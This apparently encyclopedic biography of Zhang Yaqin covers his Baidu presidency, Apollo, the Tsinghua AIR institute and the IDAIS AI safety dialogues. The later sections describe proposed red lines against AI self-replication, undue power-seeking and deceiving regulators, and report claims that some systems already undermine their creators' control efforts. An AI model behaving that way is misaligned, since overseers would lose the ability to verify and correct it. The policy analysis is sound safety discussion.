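# Zhang Yaqin: Baidu president from 2014 to 2019 and later advocate of AI safety

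## President of Baidu, 2014–2019

Zhang Yaqin, also written Ya-Qin Zhang, is a Chinese-American engineer and technology executive. From September 2014 to October 2019 he was president of Baidu, the company behind China's leading search engine. He then founded the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2023 he joined the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell in convening the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that each end in a joint statement. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm that could follow from a loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a system. Zhang had managed commercial AI at Baidu before he took up the subject, but accounts differ on exactly what he managed there.

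Zhang trained as an electrical engineer, received his doctorate from George Washington University in 1989 and worked on digital video at the American laboratories GTE and Sarnoff. Kai-Fu Lee then recruited him to Microsoft's new research laboratory in Beijing, according to South China Morning Post's *Poaching of Microsoft's top China executive a coup for Baidu*. Zhang succeeded Lee as its head in August 2000, and Microsoft turned it into Microsoft Research Asia the following year. He was corporate vice president for mobile and embedded products from 2004 to 2006 and chairman of Microsoft China from 2007 to 2012, according to Boao Forum for Asia's *ZHANG Yaqin* (2015). In 2006 he also founded Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research and development group, which had more than 3,000 scientists and engineers by the time he left. Baidu said he joined Microsoft in 1999, but *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a profile by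 the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, gives 1998. By that date, he spent sixteen years at the company.

### What he ran, and what others ran

In 2014 Baidu made its money from search. Businesses bid for keywords and paid when a user clicked on one of their links. Its rivals were Alibaba in e-commerce and Tencent in messaging and games. Baidu was already investing heavily in research, spending 7.0 billion yuan that year, or 14.2% of revenue. Four months before Zhang arrived, it had made Andrew Ng, the founder of the Google Brain project, its chief scientist and head of its laboratories in Beijing and Silicon Valley (Baidu, 2014).

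Zhang's job was narrower than the second-in-command role his title suggests. Baidu (2014) announced on 9 September that he was president "in charge of new business", reporting to Robin Li, the company's founder, chairman and chief executive. Other executives kept the search business, the mobile products and most of the engineering.

The best evidence for what Zhang did each year is the section on officers in Baidu's annual reports, which describes their duties as of early the following year. In the report for 2014, Zhang was responsible for new business, and Jing Wang, a senior vice president, was responsible for commercial products and technology. In Baidu's *Form 20-F* for 2015 (the annual report that foreign companies with US listings file), Zhang was responsible for marketing as well as emerging businesses and operations, and Jing Wang was responsible for the technology functions. Fortune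 (2016) described Jing Wang that June as the executive in charge of autonomous driving, and he promised mass production of self-driving cars within five years.

In January 2017, Baidu hired Qi Lu, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, as chief operating officer and group president. His duties covered technology and products as well as operations, marketing and sales (Baidu, 2017). Every head of a business unit would now report to Lu, according to Shine's *Baidu appoints new president*, so Lu ranked between Zhang and Robin Li. In its report for 2016, written after Lu arrived, Baidu listed Zhang as president in charge of "technology, emerging business, and global business operations", but it also listed technology under Lu, along with "our intelligent driving business". Lu was probably responsible for technology across the company, and Zhang for parts of it below him. The report for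 2017 has the same overlap and gives Zhang's title as "President, New Business".

Jing Wang left in March 2017 to start his own driverless-car company, and Ng left the same month (Caixin Global, *Baidu Shares Sink After Key Executive Steps Aside*, 2018). Neither job went to Zhang. Lu ran the driving group himself (KrASIA, *Baidu lost its top AI expert LU Qi*). Another executive, Haifeng Wang, oversaw machine learning, computer vision, speech and language, according to Baidu's announcement of his promotion in May 2018 (Baidu, 2018).

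That promotion was part of a reshuffle that followed Lu's resignation. The reshuffle put Zhang in charge of self-driving cars. Zhenyu Li, the general manager of the driving group, would now report to Zhang, who would again report to Robin Li. Lu's departure took effect in July 2018, so Zhang directly oversaw self-driving for about fifteen months of his five years as president.

Later biographies of Zhang don't say when he held each of his duties at Baidu. Tsinghua University's staff profile, *YA-QIN ZHANG*, describes him as the president responsible for autonomous driving, cloud computing, emerging business and technology from 2014 to 2019. The Committee of 100 adds AI chips, research and development, marketing, government relations and global operations. He held many of these duties at some point; the annual reports confirm marketing for one year and global operations for another. But the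 profiles combine duties he held at different times and leave out Jing Wang, Ng, Lu and Haifeng Wang. Even before he left, when he announced his retirement in March 2019, Luna Lin wrote in *Baidu's Zhang Yaqin to retire this October* that he had joined in 2014 to lead "intelligent driving and emerging businesses", although Baidu's 2014 announcement had not mentioned cars.

Zhang has a stronger claim to credit for Baidu's cloud computing business. According to China Daily's *On the move* (2019), he first worked on finance, education and expansion abroad, then spent his last two years at Baidu on cloud services, chips, quantum computing and selling AI to other businesses. Sarah Dai, in *Baidu to speed up promotion of younger talent*, also writes that he oversaw the restructuring and commercialisation of the cloud and AI business in those two years. Of the earlier ventures, finance had the fastest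 reported growth. Baidu's interest income from financial services was insignificant in 2015 and 2016 but reached 3.5 billion yuan in 2017, about 4% of the company's revenue.

### Apollo and Level 4

Baidu began investing in self-driving research in 2015 and tested a car on Beijing's highways and roads late that year. At the end of 2016 it gave rides to more than 200 guests at a conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China, according to Shine's *Baidu to roll out production of self-driving cars next year* (2017). In April 2017, with Lu in charge, it announced Apollo, an open platform of software and partnerships for self-driving vehicles, named after the American moon programme.

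The engineering aim was what the industry calls Level 4 automation, which needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. At Level 3, the car drives itself some of the time, but a person must be ready to take over. Because Level 4 applies only within those limits, a minibus that circles a park on a fixed route can qualify and still be useless on the street outside. Baidu left out these limits in its 2018 prospectus, which described Level 4 simply as "fully autonomous".

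A self-driving vehicle has to recognise its surroundings, locate itself on a detailed map, decide what to do, and then steer and brake, all very quickly. Apollo offered open-source software for this, which outside companies and programmers could use and build on. Partners would supply the vehicles, sensors and other components, according to Fortune's *Chinese Search Behemoth Baidu Set to Launch Self-Driving Car Technology in July* (2017). Baidu partnered with the carmaker BAIC on cars and with King Long on minibuses. By November 2017 more than 6,000 developers were using the platform, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu Will Start Small-Scale Autonomous Minibus Trials in July Next Year* (2017).

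Baidu needed another source of income to support the software it gave away, but growth in its search and advertising business had weakened in 2016. A scandal had also damaged its reputation after a student with cancer followed a sponsored search result to an expensive and questionable treatment, and died. In MIT Technology Review's *The President of Search Giant Baidu Has Global Plans* (2017), the interviewer asked Zhang how spending on AI would turn into revenue. Zhang answered that AI would be like electricity. He said Baidu had built a platform on which it and its partners could offer services to many industries, and that many of those services would probably become bigger than search. His example was a partnership with Bosch, the German car parts maker, around Baidu's high-definition maps. This suggests that Baidu made the driving software free but kept the maps, and the services around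 them, to charge for.

Zhang at first acted as a spokesman for Apollo, and from mid-2018 he was the executive in charge of it. He also became chairman of the Apollo Industry Alliance, the association of the platform's partners, in 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Zhang Ya-Qin*. Biographies he used after leaving Baidu still listed that title. They give the number of partners as 160 or 200 but do not describe the chairman's duties, so the post is weak evidence that he shaped the technology.

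### Promises and deliveries

Several people at Baidu predicted when driverless cars would arrive in these years, and Zhang's predictions were not the boldest. In April 2017 the company committed to releasing technology for restricted environments that July and to reaching fully autonomous driving on highways and open city roads by 2020. Robin Li went further in October. Fox Business' *Baidu Plans Fully Self-Driving Bus in China Next Year* reported his timeline of a self-driving bus on a designated route in 2018, partly autonomous cars in mass production by 2019 and fully autonomous ones by 2021. Li had by then received a police ticket for riding in a driverless car on a Beijing ring road, and he joked that if the police were already ticketing such cars, mass production could not be far off.

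Zhang made two testable predictions in 2017. The Korean business outlet Pulse reported him as saying that Baidu was ready to put self-driving vehicles on the road the next year. This proved true in a narrow sense. In early 2018 Baidu received some of the first licences to test on open roads in Beijing, Chongqing and Fujian province, and in July commercial production began on Level 4 minibuses without steering wheels and on small driverless delivery vehicles (Baidu, 2018). Li's bus also arrived on time. But none of this let ordinary passengers ride in driverless cars on ordinary streets, which many people would have taken "on the road" to mean.

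In the MIT Technology Review interview that June, Zhang also predicted that Baidu's cars might be in widespread public use before those of its American competitors. He said that roads and traffic were more complex in China than in the United States, but that the technology would first be used in restricted areas, where Chinese regulators were "more flexible and open-minded". Mayors were offering to build special zones, and a couple of major ports wanted the technology for their trucks. He was right that restricted areas would come first. Widespread use was further off, since even Robin Li's timetable allowed until 2021 for fully autonomous cars to reach mass production. Zhang had left Baidu by the time that deadline and the company's own 2020 deadline arrived, but he continued to make forecasts about driverless cars.

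### What he said about safety

Zhang made his fullest remarks on safety from this period as head of Baidu's 1,200-person security division, in Synced's *Baidu President Ya-Qin Zhang Talks AI Security* (2018). He warned that AI models are complicated and can themselves be attacked. He cited an experiment in which researchers put strips of tape on a stop sign, which caused an AI system to read it as a 60-mile-an-hour speed limit. He explained that image-recognition networks can be very sensitive to changes of angle, position and size, and that engineers need to make them more robust. He did not think that doctored inputs like the taped sign could be used for large-scale attacks, but he gave no reason.

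Cars worried him more than phones did, because a fault in a car can injure someone. A hacker could disable the brakes or falsify the vehicle's position by interfering with the satellite signal. He thought traditional carmakers did not really understand information security. He also argued that open source had made Apollo very robust, because outside experts attacked the public code and sent back defences. This argument bears on later disputes about publishing AI models. He said that more than half of Apollo's code had to do with security, but the interviewer did not press him on that figure.

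Zhang said less about AI in general. When Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a body that companies and civil-society groups use to work out good practice, he said that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought" but considered from the start of every project. The same Partnership on AI announcement mentioned a safety report on Apollo that Baidu had published in July 2018. In spring 2018, after the scandal over Facebook's user data, *Protecting user data is paramount, Baidu chief says* (Ma, 2018) quoted him as calling security and privacy "the prerequisite for us to do everything else".

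These concerns about hackers, faulty recognition and leaked data are those of an executive with products to protect. Zhang did tell Synced that AI, then in a supporting role, might soon become a decision maker in security work. He presented this as a technical prospect and did not ask whether people could still overrule it. In none of these statements did he mention loss of control, the danger at the centre of his later work.

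### Retirement

On 15 March 2019, Robin Li told Baidu's staff that Zhang, then 53, would retire in October. Zhang was the first to use a new retirement scheme for senior executives, which Li tied to a plan to promote managers born in the 1980s and 1990s. Li said Zhang wanted more time with his family after years of dedicated work. He said Zhang's achievements included combining cloud computing with AI, building Apollo, and work on chips and quantum technology, Yicai Global reported.

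In a letter he posted the same day, Zhang called retiring "a very tough decision" but wrote that he was happy to do it with a "relieved and reassured state of mind". He planned to spend his time on teaching, research, academic exchanges and philanthropy, and above all on his family.

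## The Tsinghua institute and Zhang's forecasts, 2020–2026

Zhang's retirement lasted about two months. Qiu Yong, the president of Tsinghua University, approached him as soon as he left Baidu, according to Bo's *独家对话张亚勤* ("An Exclusive Conversation with Zhang Yaqin"). On 31 December 2019, the university announced that he would take a chair in intelligent science at its School of Vehicle and Mobility, according to Xu's *Baidu Ex-President Zhang Yaqin to Take Up Tsinghua University Chair* (2020). The university also asked him to set up a research institute. Jiqizhixin's *张亚勤正式加盟清华大学,任「智能科学」讲席教授* (2020) lists its first aims as autonomous driving, the internet of things (networks of connected sensors and devices) and brain-like intelligence.

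The institute, AIR, opened on 1 December 2020. Zhang's co-founders included Ma Wei-Ying, who had run the AI laboratory at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At the opening Zhang signed cooperation contracts with Lenovo, the software company AsiaInfo, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Baidu, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AIR Establishment and Contract Signing Ceremony Was Held* (2021). Zhenyu Li, who had worked under Zhang on self-driving cars, signed for Baidu.

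AIR's research has shifted somewhat since then. In 2021 Zhang was promoting life science and green computing, which aims to cut computers' energy use. By 2024 the institute had three directions: robots and driverless vehicles, the internet of things (including green computing and small models that run on devices), and healthcare, including drug discovery. By October 2026 it had five teams, for transport, healthcare, the internet of things, big data and embodied AI (AI that controls a robot or another machine) (NetEase's *新质策源导刊丨AI的起点和终点是帮助更多人* (2026)).

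### Companies and valuations

AIR works with more than 20 large companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, often through joint laboratories. Many of its students intern at such firms. Zhang reasons that doctoral students can write algorithms and papers on campus but need real data and a real system to find out whether their work holds up.

By June 2026 ten companies had come out of the institute. Together they had raised about 15 billion yuan and were valued at about 150 billion yuan, according to Hai (2026), in *对话张亚勤* ("A Conversation with Zhang Yaqin"). One of them is the drug-discovery company Helixon, which the AIR professor Peng Jian founded and where he works full-time.

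Zhang told Hai that a valuation like 150 billion doesn't mean much, since it reflects what investors expect. A company has to turn its technology into revenue and profit, and most of AIR's companies were still trying to prove themselves. He insisted that AIR is a research institution rather than an incubator and that it produces only one or two companies a year. He also thought most professors were unsuited to running a business. At AIR, the scientist usually contributes the technology and someone else is chief executive.

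Zhang compared the state of AI with the internet in 1998 or 1999, saying that many AI companies were bubbles but the industry as a whole was not. He said China had several hundred robot companies, of which perhaps 20 would be left in three or four years. This warning also applies to his own institute. About a third of the commercial output of AIR's innovation centre in Wuxi is in embodied AI, according to CNFOL's *探寻人工智能 2026上线｜杨澜对话张亚勤* (2026).

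### DAIR-V2X: combining car and roadside sensors

A sensor on a pole at a junction can often see what a parked lorry hides from a self-driving car. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022) released *DAIR-V2X*, the first large dataset of real recordings that combine views from the car and the roadside. They drove a car with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, through 28 junctions in a self-driving test area in Beijing. Each junction had its own camera and a higher-resolution lidar. The team collected 71,254 lidar frames and as many camera images, and annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

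For the main test, the researchers used about 9,300 pairs of frames that the car and the roadside equipment at the junction had recorded within ten milliseconds of each other. They trained a standard detection program to draw the boxes itself, and compared two ways of combining the data. In late fusion, the roadside equipment detects objects and sends only its boxes, which the car matches with its own. In early fusion, the equipment sends all its raw lidar measurements, and the car runs the detector on the merged data.

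The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A box counted as correct if the volume it shared with the true box was at least half the volume the two covered together. These are the lidar results of Yu and colleagues:

| Method | Overall score | Score at 50–100 metres | Data sent per frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car only | 31.3 | 12.6 | none |
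| Roadside only | 17.6 | 9.2 | 336 bytes |
| Late fusion | 41.9 | 18.8 | 336 bytes |
| Early fusion | 50.0 | 33.1 | 1.38 million bytes |

Early fusion beat late fusion at every distance, by the widest margin at 30–50 metres, but it needed about 4,000 times as much data. Delay lowered the late-fusion score, which fell to 35.3 when the researchers used roadside frames from two steps (about a fifth of a second) earlier. They recovered 1.4 points by estimating each object's speed from two successive roadside frames and moving its box forward.

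The experiment measured detection, not crashes, in one part of Beijing, so we can't infer from it how many accidents roadside sensors would prevent. *ViCo3D* (2026) still uses the dataset as a benchmark.

Zhang is not one of the paper's eleven authors, six of whom were at AIR and five at Baidu. They thanked Baidu's Apollo platform for its support. Zhang seems to rely less on roadside equipment than they do. They wrote that cooperation between vehicles and infrastructure is required for Level 5 driving, which has no limits on place or conditions. Zhang wrote in 2024 that each car must be able to drive by itself, with the road as an extra layer of safety.

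### DAPO: training a language model to reason

*DAPO* (Qiying Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a reinforcement learning method of the same name, developed at a joint laboratory of AIR and ByteDance. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, after training Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public). Yu's team started with the same model and used a standard method called GRPO, but reached only 30%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper.

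In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in this case. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The "advantage" of each answer decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

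The team made four changes:

- **Dynamic sampling** discards questions that the model always or never gets right, and draws new ones until the batch is full.
- **Clip-Higher** loosens a limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). Under the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so unusual lines of reasoning struggle to catch on and the answers become nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%.
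- **Token-level loss** gives every token in the group equal weight. GRPO gives every answer equal weight, which dilutes each token in a long answer. It therefore does too little to reinforce good long reasoning or to discourage long gibberish.
- **Overlong reward shaping** deals with answers that hit the length limit. Penalising them outright can punish sound reasoning, so the team first ignored them in training and then added a penalty that grows gradually with length.

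They added these changes one at a time. Ignoring cut-off answers raised the score from 30 to 36, Clip-Higher to 38, the gradual length penalty to 41, token-level loss to 42 and dynamic sampling to 50. This beat DeepSeek's 47 in half the training steps. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added. The AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so the three-point lead over DeepSeek equals about one problem. The team also published its code and data along with the method, which was probably the more lasting contribution.

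Zhang is an author of this paper. He appears in its list of contributions as one of eight supervisors, not among those who worked on the algorithm, code or data.

### Does AIR do safety research?

DAIR-V2X is about road safety and DAPO makes models more capable; neither addresses loss of control. In a 2024 statement published by Tsinghua AIR, Zhang said the institute had recently made significant progress in research on AI governance and risk. He named no project, paper or team, and then described the international dialogues he had attended. None of AIR's five teams in 2026 focuses on safety.

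One reason may be that Tsinghua had already given governance to another body, the Institute for AI International Governance, which it founded in June 2020, six months before AIR opened. Qiu described AIR as the university's engine for industry. Some AIR researchers may well work on safety, but there is little sign of a substantial programme. Zhang has asked companies and research institutions to spend at least 10% of their investment in large models on risk research, without saying how much AIR spends.

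### Three kinds of intelligence

Zhang divides AI into digital, physical and biological intelligence, a scheme he says he came up with about ten years ago. Digital intelligence handles information such as text, images and code. Physical intelligence acts in the world through cars, robots and other machines. Biological intelligence connects AI to living organisms, for example through brain-computer interfaces, and also includes drug discovery.

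He uses the division to explain why progress is uneven. Developers of language models had two decades of internet text and pictures to train on, and a computer can check code or mathematics quickly. Robot data are scarce and scattered, and a robot has to wait for real objects to move. AIR is working on one remedy: building a simulation from real scenes, training the robot in it, then testing it in the real world again. Zhang admits what works in a simulator may fail outside it.

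In June 2024 he gave dates for the scheme in a paper, *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some Views on the Development of AI"). He expected general AI in 15 to 20 years, between 2039 and 2044. Digital intelligence would pass a "new Turing test" within five years, physical intelligence within ten and biological intelligence within twenty. In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Zhang defined the new test only for driving, so most of these forecasts are hard to check.

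The digital step looks likely to arrive on time or early. In an October 2026 interview with the China Economic Times, which NetEase republished, Zhang said that coding agents had been the great advance of 2025 and that AI could now solve hard mathematical problems. His date for general AI is late partly because he also requires machines to master the physical and biological worlds. If the definition covered only work done on a computer, general AI would probably arrive much sooner than 2039.

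He doesn't seem to have changed that date. His editorial *抓住人工智能大机遇* (2025) ("Seizing the Great Opportunity of AI") mentions general AI without giving a date. In September 2026, according to Caixin's *张亚勤：AI智能分布将出现三类二八分化* (2026), he predicted that 80% of large models would be open-weight, 80% of computing power would be outside data centres, and 80% of the computing for AI models would go to training after the initial stage. He gave no deadline for these predictions either. The last two would favour AIR's own work on small models and reinforcement learning.

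He has pushed his robot forecasts back a little. In 2024 he said that within ten years robots would outnumber people and humanoid robots would gradually enter some homes. In October 2026 he still expected it to take about ten years for robots to outnumber people. That June he had said that general-purpose home robots might take more than ten years, because scientists had not yet solved some basic problems of dealing with people in unpredictable settings. He expects wide use in particular industrial and social settings in four to five years.

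### Driverless cars

Zhang's forecasts for cars are easier to check. In the 2024 paper he predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for 2025, when driverless cars would match an experienced human driver in a large city with complex traffic. He also said driverless cars should be at least ten times as safe as human drivers and drive naturally, a stricter standard that he expected them to meet within about five years.

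The first prediction was roughly right, though perhaps a year early. By November 2026 the robotaxi company Pony.ai was running a commercial service without safety drivers across more than 1,000 square kilometres of Guangzhou, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). But it reached more of the central districts only after receiving a new licence in April 2026.

The evidence for tenfold safety is weaker. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the safety record of robotaxis was about ten times that of human drivers (Ifeng Tech's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026)). He runs one of the largest robotaxi services, and the report gives no details of how he made the comparison. Zhang made a more cautious claim a few weeks earlier, that the leading companies were now safer than human drivers. Insurance prices also suggest that robotaxis are safer, but by less than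 tenfold. Pony.ai pays about 40% as much to insure one of its newest robotaxis as it would for a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025, though premiums depend on more than the number of crashes.

Zhang's forecast that 10% of new cars would have Level 4 capability by 2030 looks much too optimistic. China alone buys more than 20 million new cars a year, so 10% would be over two million Level 4 cars annually. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its rival WeRide had a fleet of more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries in July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026). *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026) reported that Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter.

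These services are growing fast, but robotaxis alone will not reach millions of sales by 2030. To reach that number, carmakers would have to sell Level 4 cars to ordinary drivers. Money is also a constraint. Pony.ai and WeRide were still making losses in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hongxing Capital's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen covered their running costs, but not the company's research and expansion.

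Zhang has kept to the 10% figure, though in the 2025 editorial he raised it slightly, to more than 10% of new cars by 2030. He also predicted that driverless cars would have their "DeepSeek moment" by that year, but did not say whether the "ChatGPT moment" he had forecast for 2025 had arrived.

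## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2026

Zhang's best-known work on AI safety has been outside his institute, in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In October 2023 he convened the first of the five dialogues held so far, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the dialogues. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research group FAR.AI. The partners for the first meeting were FAR.AI, the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, or CHAI (CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023)). The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford.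 Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* puts the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably through confusion with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held there two weeks later.

### What Zhang signed

| Meeting | Dates | Main subject | Did Zhang sign? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Regulating the most capable AI | Yes |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines | Yes |
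| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safety cases and verification | Unclear |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Deceptive AI | Yes |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks | Yes |

IDAIS includes Zhang in its full list of signatories for the Shanghai meeting. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) and the Chinese news site Huanqiu named leading signatories without mentioning him, but the full list is better evidence than a partial one. He may not have attended in person; Bengio, who also signed, took part remotely.

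It is less clear whether Zhang signed the Venice statement. He attended the meeting, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), but his name is missing from the IDAIS list of signatories. FAR.AI's page labels him a Venice signatory, but it also labels McGurk an Oxford signatory, and McGurk is not among the 19 names that CHAI published. It seems more likely that Zhang's name was left off the IDAIS list by mistake than that he refused to sign, since there is no evidence that he objected to the statement and his own institute printed it in full.

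It isn't possible to tell which parts of the statements Zhang wrote or argued for. At Oxford he said it was "crucial for governments and AI corporations to invest heavily" in safety research and engineering. He may also have helped bring in Chinese industry, though the evidence is only circumstantial. The Beijing signatories included ByteDance's head of research and the chairman of AsiaInfo, and both companies work with AIR.

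### Oxford: registration, audits and shutdown

The Oxford statement was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The signatories feared that people would misuse these systems, for example to develop weapons of mass destruction. They also feared that future systems might "escape human control altogether".

They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Independent auditors would examine each frontier developer's information security and the safety of its models. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave, so that officials could compare the predictions with what happened.

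The signatories also called for red lines, which are behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have, whatever the benefit. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately.

That last demand is impossible to meet for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and nobody can find and delete all the copies. The signatories wanted registration to cover open-source copies and modified versions, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it is unlikely to register it.

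Their most specific demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that government agencies fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. They repeated the figure in Beijing but did not explain it either time. In Venice they asked instead for international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research, and in London they gave no figure. Zhang, speaking for himself, has asked for 10%.

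Any such target depends on what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell, so a company could get much closer to a third just by relabelling work it already does.

### Beijing: five red lines

At Oxford the scientists had asked for red lines without saying what they should be. Five months later they proposed five, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

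1. Without "explicit human approval and assistance", no system should be able to make copies of itself, improve itself or build another that is at least as capable.
2. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
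5. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The other limits depend on the fifth, because regulators can't enforce them on a system that hides what it can do. The fifth is also the hardest to check, since a system that consistently deceived its examiners would pass their tests.

The signatories said the list was incomplete and that they would add to it at later meetings. Zhang has separately put forward a shorter list of his own. On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials at a private meeting. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS, but this did not commit them to anything.

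### Venice: thresholds, safety cases and verification

In Venice, the scientists worked out how a regulator might stop a system before it crossed a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers would have to submit a safety case for any model above them.

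A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write safety cases. The signatories wanted a quantitative one, strong enough to convince the scientific community, because tests alone give only a rough understanding of a model. States could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts had approved the safety case. Once the model was in use, software would check that the assumptions of the safety case still held and shut the model down if someone ran it in a setting the case did not cover.

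This is a high standard. Aircraft engineers can use long records of similar parts to estimate how often a part will fail, but developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a language model will deceive them. The signatories admitted that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. A regulator who applied the standard literally in 2024 would probably have had to reject every safety case for a model above the thresholds.

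The scientists also asked governments to prepare together for emergencies. An international body would ensure that each country registered its models, reported incidents and had contingency plans. Researchers would look for ways for one state to check another's claims.

### Shanghai: deceptive AI

In earlier statements, the signatories had mostly described loss of control as a future danger, but in the Shanghai statement they wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI took this as a sign of greater urgency.

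They asked developers to test their models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. They asked governments to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked funders to invest in systems that are safe by design, rather than systems with safeguards added afterwards.

### London: attacks by people using AI

The London Declaration focused mainly on the danger of people using AI to carry out attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Zhang among the signatories. They predicted that within a year non-state actors with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. Such attacks could shut down hospitals,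 water supplies or electricity grids. The signatories thought some damage was now likely because preparations had started too late.

They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would make these thresholds binding rather than voluntary. The delay would give software companies time to fix the flaws that a model can find. It matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

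The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. They proposed filtering dangerous biology out of the training data for open-weight models. Users can remove a model's trained refusals fairly easily, but it is harder to add knowledge the model never acquired. The signatories expected filtering to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but not stop it. They also wanted every country to require companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders.

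The scientists mentioned loss of control only briefly in the statement, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". But they argued that the world's poor preparation for cyberattacks was a warning of how it might respond to later dangers, including loss of control.

### Does automated research cross the first line?

AI companies now use AI to develop AI, so the first Beijing line is no longer hypothetical. Suppose a laboratory's managers sign one document in January that allows its AI agents to do any research needed for the next model. If the agents then choose the experiments, write the code and oversee the training, and the new model is more capable than they are, have they crossed the line?

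They built a more capable system, which the line covers, so the answer depends on whether they met the condition of "explicit human approval and assistance", which requires both.

Whether people assisted depends on how much the agents can do alone. If engineers must finish tasks that the agents can't, the agents needed human help to build the new model, and the laboratory has not crossed the line. Counting tasks gives only a rough idea of this, because the training may depend on the few that people still do.

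Once agents can do nearly all of the work, only the approval is left, and the January document is a weak form of it. The document is explicit, since somebody wrote and signed it, but nobody approved the particular model that the agents built or knew in January what it would be able to do. The line also concerns what a system is *able* to do without approval. Once the managers have signed, nothing prevents the agents from making repeated improvements without asking again.

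On the better reading, therefore, blanket approval does not count, and a laboratory crosses the line when its agents no longer need human help and no person has to authorise each new model. A company could still argue that blanket approval is enough, because the Beijing signatories did not say how specific an approval must be. The Venice proposal would largely settle the matter, because requiring independent experts to approve a safety case before further training means that somebody outside the company has to consider each advanced model separately.

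### "Unduly"

The second line prohibits only undue increases in power or influence, but the Beijing signatories did not say what makes an increase undue. An agent that requests more computing power to finish a job increases its power, and an assistant that millions of people consult has influence, yet few people would want to ban either. Without a definition, a developer could argue that almost anything its system did served a legitimate task.

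Early-warning thresholds help only a little here, because a regulator can't measure how close a model is to a line that nobody has defined. In Venice the signatories acknowledged that scientists needed fuller agreement on the red lines. The Shanghai request for verifiable lines is a better answer, since drafters would have to replace "unduly" with something an inspector can observe. One candidate could be an agent obtaining passwords, money or computing power without authorisation. This would miss subtler ways of gaining influence, such as flattering the people who decide how widely to use the system, but two inspectors would usually reach the same verdict.

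### What a system can do and what it does

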